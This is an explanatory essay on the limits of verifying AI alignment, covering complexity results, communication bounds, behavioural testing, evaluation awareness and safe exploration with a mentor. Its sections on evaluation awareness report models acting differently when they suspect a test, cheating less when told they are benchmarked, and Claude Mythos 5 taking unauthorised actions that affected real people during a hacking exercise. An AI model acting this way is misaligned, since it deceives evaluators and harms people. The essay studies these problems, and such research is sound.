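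If a problem is NP-hard, no program solves it in polynomial time unless P = NP. It may still take much less than exponential time, because there is a lot of room between polynomial and exponential. For n = 10,000, n² is a hundred million, 2^√n is about 10^30, and 2^n is about 10^3,010. Some NP-complete problems fall in between, such as the problem of deciding whether a given number of countries can be chosen on a map so that no two share a border. Known methods solve this in roughly 2^√n steps, up to a constant in the exponent.

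Researchers needed a stronger assumption to conclude that a problem takes exponential time. Many used the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. ETH is the assumption that, for some constant c > 0, every program that solves 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its method on 16 October with no human input. Both companies also produced proofs that a computer can check. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method as roughly

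2^(a · n · log log n / √(log n)),

where a is a constant. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so for any c the method eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps.

Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every setting unless the problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (the conditions in the list). No computer could store a problem that large, so the refutation doesn't help anyone check a neural network today. It removes a reason to believe that such checks must take exponential time, but as Fortnow points out, the consequences people drew from ETH may still be true.

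The new method also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow cites the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Translating it into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the speedup disappears. The same is probably true of checking neural networks, because the translation needs extra variables for the arithmetic at every neuron.

P versus NP remains open. In *Computational Complexity*'s "3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!" (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes he had written two years earlier on why people believed various hardness conjectures. One reason was always that many people had looked for a faster method and failed. That reason now looks weaker, since AI systems have refuted ETH and two of the other conjectures in his notes. Gasarch also believed that P ≠ NP because a polynomial-time program for 3-SAT would yield one for every problem in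 NP, but he knew of no comparable theorem supporting ETH. He now suggests replacing ETH with a weaker conjecture, that for some c between 0 and 1, no program solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps.

The results about networks depend on conjectures to different degrees:

| Question | Difficulty | Could a polynomial-time method still exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Can a ReLU network give an output in a certain range? | NP-complete | Yes, if P = NP |
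| Does a two-layer transformer avoid an output on all texts up to a maximum length? | coNP-complete | Yes, if P = NP |
| Does a simplified, fixed-precision transformer say "yes" to any text, however long? | EXPSPACE-complete | No |
| Does a two-layer transformer that blends information from many positions say "yes" to any text, however long? | Undecidable | No |

The third answer doesn't depend on a conjecture, because mathematicians have proved that some problems solvable with exponential memory can't be solved with polynomial memory. The fourth comes from a theorem by Sälzer and colleagues about transformers that have no information about word order. In every row, a "method" means one that works for all networks of that kind.

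Gumbau Mezquita argues that an AI which improves itself needs a specification in a very expressive logic, and that checking such specifications is PSPACE-hard even in a fixed, finite environment. He then says that if P ≠ PSPACE, some of them have no sub-exponential checking procedure, but this doesn't follow. If P ≠ PSPACE, PSPACE-hard problems can't be solved in polynomial time, but as far as anyone has proved, every problem in PSPACE might still be solvable in about n^(log n) steps, which is sub-exponential. For n = 1,000 that is around 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for 2^n, though both are far too many for any existing computer. His wider conclusion, that no verifier for all these machines can be sound, complete and tractable, requires only the weaker claim about polynomial time.

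He illustrates intractability with chess, which is finite but has around 10^44 positions, and says that finding an efficient supervising algorithm for it is equivalent to settling whether P = PSPACE. But complexity classes describe how the computation required grows as the board gets larger, and ordinary chess has only one size of board. A proof also doesn't necessarily have to examine every position. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and in 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team examined only a small fraction of them to prove that perfect play leads to a draw.

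### The cost of agreeing on objectives

Some lower bounds would hold even if P = NP. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) counts the messages that people and AIs must exchange to agree on what they want. His main results assume they have unlimited computing power, so faster programs wouldn't reduce the number of messages needed.

His model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. A task has D possible states, and each objective gives every state a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs about which state is the real one. They exchange messages until, for each objective, the scores that any two agents expect differ by at most ε, with a probability of more than 1 − δ. If ε is 0.05, for example, an agent that expects an honesty score of 0.80 counts as agreeing with one that expects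 0.83.

Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every way of communicating requires at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits. The N² reflects the number of pairs of agents, since every pair has to agree. With 5 objectives, 10 agents and an ε of one in a thousand, the formula gives about 5,000 bits, ignoring a constant factor. With a million objectives it gives a billion bits, which is still only about 125 megabytes.

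The requirement becomes impossible to meet only when the number of objectives is astronomical. Nayebi gives the example of a separate objective for each state of the world. If a state consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10^30 states, and the agents would need around 10^33 bits. He concludes that encoding all human values is "inherently intractable", and that people should agree on a small set of objectives instead.

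The formula shows that a huge list of unrelated objectives would be intractable, but whether human values form such a list is an open empirical question. A short rule such as "never lie" applies to an enormous number of states, so covering many states doesn't require many objectives. People also have to store their values in their brains, which limits how many independent ones they can have. Nayebi's advice to compress the objectives makes sense only if human values don't form such a list, or if people are willing to leave some values out.

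The number of states may be a bigger obstacle than the number of objectives. For a narrower class of methods, in which each bit changes beliefs by a limited amount and the agents reconcile their starting beliefs in a particular way, Nayebi proves a larger bound:

M × N² × (Dν + log(1/ε)).

Here ν measures how far apart the starting beliefs are. If D is 10^30 and ν is not tiny, even one objective requires too much computing. He also shows that agents that learn by sampling can miss rare, dangerous states, and infers that "reward hacking is globally inevitable", meaning that AIs will exploit flaws in the scores they learn from. "Inevitable" seems too strong, because these bounds hold for specially constructed cases. An agent that can inspect a rule or a program may also learn about rare states without sampling them.

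For two agents with limited computing power and a single objective, Nayebi gives a figure of around 10^(10^13) calls to basic operations, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is an upper bound for one method of communicating, so the agents might finish much sooner or use a better method. For agents with unlimited computing power, he proves that agreement takes at most on the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages. He describes alignment as "tractable in principle" if people restrain their objectives and exploit the structure of the task.

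An AI could also agree with people in this model without being aligned, because it could share their expectations about how honest each action would be and still choose to lie. Nayebi therefore needs a separate argument about how an AI would act on a small set of objectives, which he offers in related work on machines that accept human control.

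## What behaviour can and cannot reveal about a machine's goals

A program that verifies a neural network reads all of its weights. Most people who test an AI can't read its weights or can't interpret them, so they ask it questions and judge the answers. Those answers may not contain the information they need, however fast their computers are.

### Two machines that answer alike

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simple machine that has a threshold θ between 0 and 1. Given a number x in the same range, the machine answers 1 if x is greater than θ and 0 otherwise. Agarwal calls it aligned if it answers 1 for at least 95% of the range, which means θ is at most 0.05. A machine with a threshold of 0.04 is therefore aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they disagree only about numbers between 0.04 and 0.06. Both answer 1 for 0.15, 0.3,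 0.5, 0.7 and 0.85, so testing them on those numbers can't show which one is aligned.

More questions shrink the gap but never close it. If a tester asks n questions, they divide the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 intervals. The widths of the intervals add up to 1, so at least one interval has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Now suppose that the line between aligned and misaligned thresholds runs through the middle of that interval. Machines with thresholds in the lower half are aligned, machines with thresholds in the upper half are not, and they all answer the n questions identically. A sound verifier can't pass any of them, so it wrongly rejects every machine in the lower half, which has a width of at least

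1/(2(n + 1)).

With nine questions, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and a threshold of 0.05, the verifier rejects every aligned machine.

Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable, though it can have any two of these properties. Reluplex isn't tractable, some quicker programs aren't complete, and a verifier that passes everything isn't sound.

The formula assumes that the tester chooses all the questions first and that the line then falls in the widest gap. If the tester already knows that the line is at 0.05, asking about 0.05 is almost enough. A machine that answers 1 must have a threshold below 0.05, so a verifier that asks only this question is sound, and the only aligned machine it rejects is the one with a threshold of exactly 0.05. A tester who doesn't know where the line is can still use each answer to choose the next question, halving the range of possible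 thresholds each time. Twenty such questions locate the threshold to within about a millionth, while twenty questions chosen in advance leave a gap of at least 1/21.

Halving works because these machines are orderly. If one answers 1 at 0.5, it also answers 1 at every higher number. But a language model that refuses a thousand dangerous requests may still agree to the next one. To cover machines like this, Agarwal assumes that for any finite set of questions, two machines exist that give the same answers but differ in how aligned they are. The assumption is realistic for flexible machines, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

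### Reading the machine

Agarwal's proof also assumes that two machines that give the same answers must get the same verdict. That is true of a black-box verifier, but a white-box verifier can read θ and check whether it is at most 0.05, which makes it sound, complete and extremely fast. So the trade-off holds for the machines in Agarwal's example only if the verifier is limited to querying them.

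Agarwal argues that this barrier would remain even if P = NP, because a fast verifier can examine only finitely many inputs. But a verifier that reads θ can cover infinitely many inputs with one proof, and if P = NP, a fast program could check a ReLU network across a whole region of inputs. For white-box verifiers, the trade-off therefore comes from the NP-hardness of checking networks, not from missing information.

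An experiment in the paper shows the same confusion. Agarwal trained a network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs to give an output of at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region. A quick method that calculates a range for each neuron could certify at most 49% of the square. Agarwal treats this as confirmation of the theorem about questions, but the method uses the network's weights, not questions. A slower method could easily have checked the whole square, since 32 ReLUs with two inputs divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the network's output is linear in each. The network was also right on only 95% of a grid of test points, so its output may not have reached 0.5 everywhere in the square.

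White-box access supplies the missing information, because the code and weights of a fixed machine determine how it responds to every input. With unlimited time, a verifier could work out all the responses and wouldn't need to know whether the machine had a goal. People look for goals because their time is limited and they want to predict behaviour in cases they haven't checked.

Nobody knows in general which patterns in a network's weights amount to a goal. The meaning of θ is clear only because Agarwal defined alignment in terms of it, whereas a language model has billions of unlabelled weights. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats it as an open problem to show that some pattern inside a network corresponds to robust alignment rather than to a habit that appears only in certain situations.

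### Different goals, same behaviour

Someone who knew everything a machine would ever do might still not know what it wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They were studying AIs that learn what people want by watching them, but their mathematics applies to any agent.

An agent can be modelled as two parts, a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives a score to each action in each situation, and the planner turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. If the agent's behaviour is π, then any pair (p, R) with p(R) = π is a possible explanation of it.

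Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because the planner, which turns the reward function into actions, could ignore it and always produce that behaviour. Suppose a woman drinks coffee every morning. She may like coffee and be good at getting what she likes, or she may hate it and always choose what she hates most. She may also want nothing and drink it by reflex, or want only to do whatever she does.

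The second explanation is the negation of the first. Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

More observation can't help, since the two explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation.

Scientists usually choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the explanation. Adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer, so this rule can't separate an explanation from its negation. The reflex explanation is also nearly as simple as any other, because a short program can take any explanation, compute the behaviour π from it, and relabel π as a reflex. This argument assumes a "reasonable" programming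 language, in which such steps are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable".

They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is considerably more complex than the reflex one, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible but unproved, and the result about negation doesn't depend on it.

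To choose between the explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which don't come from the observations. For example, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want rules out the woman who hates coffee, but not the woman who wants to do whatever she does, since she is perfectly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wants. Santos-Grueiro similarly says that observers can identify goals in classical settings, where the agent chooses optimally, behaves consistently and doesn't react to how observers collect the data.

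This theorem doesn't rule out verifying an alignment property that concerns only what a machine does. Both explanations predict the same actions, so the property holds under both or under neither. The difference between them matters if the planner changes. If both women became better at choosing, the one who hates coffee would stop drinking it, while the one who likes it might buy better beans. Similarly, records of a machine's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do after an upgrade.

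### Machines that react to a test

Testers see only some of a machine's behaviour, and the machine may behave differently when they are watching. Santos-Grueiro calls a machine evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal correlated with being in a test, such as the format of a request. The machine needn't understand the signal or intend to deceive anyone.

He uses the word "hypothesis" for a full description of how a machine would behave in every possible interaction. A hypothesis is verifiable under a given test if no other hypothesis gives the same probabilities for everything the tester could observe. His theorem has three assumptions:

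- the tester observes only a finite set of interactions;
- the machine's behaviour can depend on signals correlated with the test;
- two different hypotheses agree on everything in the test and disagree somewhere outside it.

No test of this kind can distinguish the two hypotheses. Every observable interaction has the same probability under both, and so does every set of results. Any rule for judging the results is therefore equally likely to reach a given conclusion whichever hypothesis is true.

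The argument depends almost entirely on the third assumption, and Santos-Grueiro says he isn't claiming a universal impossibility. If the possible machines were limited to ones that can't react to context, for instance, a test might identify the right one. His definition of "verifiable" is also stricter than testers need, because they don't have to single out one hypothesis if every hypothesis that fits the results is an aligned one. The practical question is whether real machines include an aligned one and a misaligned one that would both pass the same tests.

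In the first of Santos-Grueiro's two examples, simulated agents cross a grid that contains deadly lava. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the layouts in real use do. One agent always avoids the lava. The other avoids it only when it detects many guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky short cut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In real use, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

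The second example is a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. He trained it to print "refuse" when a message at the start announced an evaluation, and "comply" when the message announced ordinary use. It printed the right word every time on new requests, but when he reworded the messages, it was right in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases. It printed "comply" once in the 1,440 cases meant to signal ordinary use.

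He uses this model to answer people who think training favours simple behaviour and so wouldn't produce a machine that switches. About 1,500 examples were enough for an ordinary training method to produce one. But these examples showed the model exactly when to switch, so the result is weak evidence that a model would learn to switch without such examples.

Santos-Grueiro also proves a more hopeful result. If tests and real use are equally likely, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I), where I is the amount of information (using natural logarithms) that the machine's observations give about whether it is in a test. If the observations give no information, I is zero and the machine must behave the same way in both. If it has a clue that is right 60% of the time, I is about 0.02 and the limit is 20 percentage points.

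Tests are therefore more informative when they closely resemble real use. A companion paper, *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026), proposes restricting the flow of such clues inside the model. However, the limit applies to the average over all interactions. Suppose one real interaction in a million contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, such as control of a working power station. The value of I is then tiny, but the machine could still behave differently in that interaction, which may be the one that matters most.

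### Signs that current models suspect a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), says that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs of one test, a figure from December 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

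A model's reasoning can raise the possibility of a test without concluding that there is one. The measured rate of test awareness also depends on which signs researchers count and whether they read the full reasoning or a summary. In one experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), the full reasoning of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed clear awareness of a test in 5.1% of runs, while summaries showed it in 2.6%. Weaker signs appeared in 53% of the full versions and 29% of the summaries.

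A model might also suspect that it is being tested without writing so. Anthropic therefore looks for signs in the network's internal activity, and a second model judges whether awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the second model found such an effect in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Claude Opus 5.5's. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the model behaved better or worse than it otherwise would have.

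*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measures this more directly in a small experiment, using a task with an obvious way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start said the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the results very tentative. The line may also have partly hinted that cheating was unwelcome, in which case the model might have responded to a similar hint in real use.

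### What passing a test is worth

Passing a test is good evidence of alignment only if a misaligned machine would probably have failed it. Suppose an aligned machine passes a test 99% of the time and a misaligned one passes 10% of the time. Someone who began with 50% confidence that a machine was aligned should be about 91% confident after it passes. But if a misaligned machine would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time, that confidence should rise only to about 51%.

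A machine's suspicion that it is being tested is not evidence of misalignment if aligned and misaligned machines are equally likely to suspect a test. A capable machine might notice that a scenario looks artificial whether or not it is aligned, just as careful and reckless drivers both recognise a driving test. The suspicion does, however, make a pass less informative.

A failed test can be strong evidence of misalignment even if the machine believed the situation was simulated. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that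 the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the models knowing they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Repeating the same tests wouldn't settle this, because the newer models would pass under either explanation. Researchers would have to vary how much the situation resembles a test, as peralice did, or find the reason in the models' internal activity.

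## Unknown unknowns and how far they can be bounded

Testers can only look for failures they have thought of. A machine working in the open world will also meet situations that neither it nor its designers considered. Whether anyone can limit the danger from these situations depends on what knowledge is missing.

### Four kinds of ignorance

Suppose a machine runs a town's water supply. The pumps are an old type, and decades of records show that a pump of this type breaks down on one day in a hundred. The machine can't predict whether a pump will break down tomorrow, but it can use that rate to work out how many spares to keep.

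Then the town buys a new type of pump, which can run, stall or leak. The machine's model includes all three outcomes. Nobody knows their odds, but the machine can learn them by counting how often each one happens.

Next, the water goes bad after heavy rain because an old sewer that isn't on any map overflows into the reservoir. The machine's list of possible causes doesn't include the sewer, so it has a missing hypothesis. Its designers know what a sewer is and could have added one to the list.

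An engineer running the same waterworks in 1800 would have had the deeper problem of a missing concept. Nobody then knew that microbes in water cause disease, so he couldn't have put them on his list however long he thought about it.

### When the truth is not on the list

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a probability for each. After every observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely that hypothesis made the observation, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Realizability is the assumption that the truth is on the list. When it holds, the learner's predictions about the course of action it is following eventually match what happens, but otherwise the learner can become very confident of something false.

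Say the machine considers only two hypotheses: on any given day the water goes bad at random with a probability of 10%, or with a probability of 40%. In fact it goes bad on every day of heavy rain and on no other day, and heavy rain falls on 20% of days. The machine starts with 50% confidence in each hypothesis. After 100 days, 20 of them bad, the first hypothesis has gained on the second by a factor of

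(0.1^20 × 0.9^80) / (0.4^20 × 0.6^80) ≈ 111,

so the machine is 99.1% confident that the risk is 10% a day. After 200 days at the same rate, its confidence is 99.99%. On a day of heavy rain it still expects good water with a probability of 90%, and it is always wrong.

More data made this worse because Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with one another. A statistician could notice the problem with a separate check, since 20 bad days is more than three standard deviations above the 10 or so that the favoured hypothesis predicts. But that check can only show that something is missing, not that it is the sewer.

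Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, is often unrealistic for a machine in the physical world. Any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be far too large to compute with. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe a further difficulty, caused by other learners, in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some set. A strategy that does well against everything in Alice's set may lie outside the set Bob assumes for her. If she plays it, Bob's hypotheses don't include her actual strategy.

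### Humans who serve ants

Designers can add a hypothesis once somebody points it out, but it is less clear what they can do about concepts they don't have. Conitzer (2025), in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, supposes that ants had been able to align humans with the ants' interests. He assumes that the humans would do whatever the ants specified, and looks for a specification that would count as a success by the ants' own concepts. He imagines seven, each described in a short memoir by one of the humans, and finds none completely satisfactory.

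Several of them restrict the humans too much. Humans who only do tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters, never develop science, so they carry on building bridges when a disease starts killing the colonies. If they may study in their spare time, they identify the fungus responsible but still do nothing about it. If they may only inform the ants, they can tell them where food is but can't explain infection. If they may act on their theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise, they can steer an infected ant away from its colony but can't use an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

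More freedom causes other problems. Humans who get satisfaction from killing anteaters breed them on enormous farms, then release them next to the colonies and spear them. The ants can't object, because they have no concept of an anteater farm. In another memoir, the humans may change anything except the ant hill, which is sacred. They fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants on Earth, but they can't take any ants along, because that would mean altering the hills. In the last memoir, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that could understand the offer would be different from the ants that exist.

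The memoirs are examples, not a proof, and Conitzer says he may have missed a better specification. They also don't show humans straying from the purpose they were given. The bridge builders do exactly what the ants specified, but the ants lose help they didn't know how to ask for. Conitzer allows that people who wanted only a modest, fixed purpose might accept that loss.

How far the analogy applies to people depends on whether they could learn the concepts they lack. An ant could never learn what microbes are, but someone could have explained them to the engineer of 1800 in an afternoon. Conitzer doubts that people can understand everything important, because after a century they still have little intuitive understanding of quantum physics. This evidence seems weak, because physicists without that understanding still use the theory to make accurate predictions, and could advise on a decision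 that depended on it.

### Mistakes that cannot be undone

A machine can fill some gaps in its knowledge by trying things, but it may fall into a trap, which is a mistake that nobody can undo. Suppose the waterworks has a valve that nobody has ever opened. It might connect the town to a clean spring, or it might release a poison that never clears. Everything the machine has observed fits both possibilities. If it opens the valve, it might release the poison, and if it never does, it might miss the spring. So no machine can be sure of doing as well as possible in both cases.

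Much of the theory of learning by trial and error assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied agents guaranteed to eventually act optimally in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent must keep trying everything, because something it has neglected might turn out to be better. The paper proves that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or ends up permanently out of the agent's reach. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

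The proof assumes that no course of action brings nearly the maximum reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. The guarantee of optimality is also weaker than it sounds. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that an agent caught in a trap satisfies it, because all of its actions are then equally bad and therefore optimal.

The theorem doesn't apply to a machine that gives up the guarantee and leaves the valve shut. To learn what the valve does without opening it, the machine needs another source of information, such as a person to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, worked out when asking is enough. At each step, their agent sees a new situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do.

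One of their theorems shows that if the share of decisions on which the agent asks the mentor shrinks towards zero, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the long run, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, where knowing the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, and the agent makes a million decisions but asks about only 100 sections and has to guess in the rest. If half of its guesses are wrong, and each wrong guess carries an average risk of one in 40,000, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

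The other theorem is positive, but it needs two more assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn if mistakes were harmless, and advice about one situation must be nearly as safe to follow in a similar one. The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy. It asks for help at random now and then, and whenever the current situation is too unlike every situation in which it saw the mentor take the action it is considering. As the number of decisions grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of decisions on which it asks both go to zero. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), proves that an agent of this kind can earn high rewards as well as avoid disaster.

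The convergence can be very slow. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the limit on the extra risk falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)), where T is the number of decisions and n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. With only ten measurements, a million times as many decisions would roughly halve the limit. The assumption about similar situations also excludes some unknown unknowns. If the machine doesn't measure rainfall, a day made dangerous by rain can look exactly like a safe one, so the machine won't ask for help.

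### Counting surprises

People can estimate how often surprises will happen without knowing what they will be. According to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023), the method dates back to the work of Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The missing mass is the total probability of every kind of event that has not yet appeared in a sample. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is

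(kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations).

Suppose a machine has completed 10,000 tasks, and 12 kinds of failure have occurred once each, while every other outcome has occurred more than once. The estimated chance that the next task will produce a kind of failure nobody has seen before is 12/10,000, or about one in 830.

This works because if we pick one of the 10,000 tasks at random, the chance that none of the other 9,999 had the same kind of outcome is exactly 12 in 10,000. The chance is nearly the same for the next task the machine attempts, since that task is also a single draw compared with a large sample of others.

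This reasoning requires the tasks to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, an assumption stated in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). Distribution shift violates this assumption. If all 10,000 tasks took place in a dry summer, the estimate doesn't apply to the winter. It also doesn't apply to a machine that has since changed, or to one that behaves differently when it detects a test.

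Even when the assumption holds, the estimate can be wrong. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that its worst-case average squared error is about 0.61/n for n observations. For 10,000 observations, this means a typical error of about 0.008, more than six times the estimate itself. The likely error here is only a few ten-thousandths, because the worst case involves far more than 12 one-off events. But *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that, without further assumptions, no method is guaranteed to be accurate in percentage terms for every distribution. For instance, if no kind of failure had occurred exactly once, the estimate would be zero, but an unseen failure could still have a probability of one in a million.

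The estimate also doesn't measure how bad the unseen failures are. The 0.0012 could be all trivial faults, or it could include poisoning the town. Twelve harmless surprises give some reason to expect the next to be harmless too, but the formula doesn't use that information, and a catastrophe may be rarer than anything in the sample.

Good–Turing estimation can cover missing hypotheses, and even some missing concepts, because nobody has to name a failure in advance in order to count it. The engineer of 1800 could have recorded an unfamiliar illness without knowing about microbes. Someone does have to notice each failure and decide whether it is a new kind. If the town sorts its failures into finer categories, more of them will be one-offs and the estimate will rise. (A limit on the total failure rate, which the next section covers, avoids this problem because it doesn't sort failures into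 kinds.)

### A pessimist with a mentor

To prevent a catastrophe, a machine has to avoid the first one, so counting surprises afterwards isn't enough. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an idealised agent that avoids most unprecedented events, including ones its designers couldn't describe. It has a list of world models and a list of guesses about the mentor's policy. Either list may be infinite, and the agent updates both by Bayes' rule. At each step it does the following:

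1. It takes its most probable world models, in order, until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, such as 95%.
2. For every possible policy, it works out the expected reward under each of these models and keeps the lowest figure. It then picks the policy whose lowest figure is highest.
3. It draws one world model and one guess about the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and works out how well the mentor would do in that world.
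4. If the mentor would do better than the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, or if that worst case is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent acts on its own policy.

An event here is any condition on the agent's history and next action that a program can check within certain limits on time and memory. It is unprecedented if it has never happened. "Opens the untried valve" would be an event, and so would a complicated pattern of actions that nobody has thought of.

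The proof that the agent respects precedent uses a false but stubborn world model. For any event E, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until E happens, and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, this model predicts every observation as well as the truth does, so no evidence can count against it. If it is among the models the agent takes into account, the worst-case value of causing E is zero. The agent will therefore do something else, or leave the decision to the mentor. With a probability of at least

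1 − (1 − β)/(c × w),

the agent never causes E for the first time. Here w is the weight that the agent initially gives to the true world model, and c is the weight of the fearful model divided by w.

In the long run, the agent also earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. It can do better than the mentor. In one example, heads earns twice as much as tails, but the mentor chooses between them by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

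That example also reveals a gap in the protection. Someone watching the agent will eventually become 99% certain that the choices don't come from a fair coin, and reaching that certainty is itself an unprecedented event. The theorem still holds, so when β is close enough to 1, the observer must usually reach it on one of the mentor's own flips. Similarly, an agent might fill a reservoir almost to the brim, and a routine decision by the mentor might then flood the town.

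The theorem's only requirement for the mentor is that its policy is on the agent's list. But the guarantee doesn't cover anything the mentor causes, so it prevents a catastrophe only if people can trust the mentor not to cause one.

It requires much more of the world models. The list of models must include the true world and its fearful variants, so it has to contain every model within some limit on computing time and memory. Cohen and Hutter say that listing all computable models would make this assumption innocuous, but accept that the agent would then be intractable. Every reward the agent actually receives must also be above some positive minimum.

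The required pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the agent halves a model's initial weight for each extra bit in its program, and that describing E takes 30 bits. Then c is about one in a billion, and even if w is close to 1, β has to be about 0.99999999999 for the formula to guarantee 99% safety. Cohen and Hutter point out that w can become large if the mentor makes the decisions for a while at the start, but this doesn't change c, because the weights of the true model and the fearful one rise together. An agent this pessimistic would also be slow to do anything new and good, because the proof covers beneficial new events as well as disasters.

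This method handles hypotheses and concepts that are missing from the designers' minds, but only by assuming that none are missing from the agent's list. The agent faces unknown odds over known possibilities, and it is the designers who face unknown unknowns. (Yoshua Bengio's proposed bound on the probability of harm, covered in a later section, uses a similar idea.)

### Planning for the worst case in a set

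Kosoy and Appel's theory of infra-Bayesianism makes a weaker assumption about the list. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents it as a solution for learners whose hypotheses leave out the truth. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions without specifying which one will apply, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent values each action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set, and looks for the action with the highest value.

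For example, the machine at the waterworks could hold the hypothesis that the water may go bad on any day, for any reason, but that boiling makes it safe. This hypothesis is true of the town with the hidden sewer, although it doesn't mention sewers or rain. If an epidemic would be much worse than the burden of boiling, a machine that plans for the worst case will boil the water every day.

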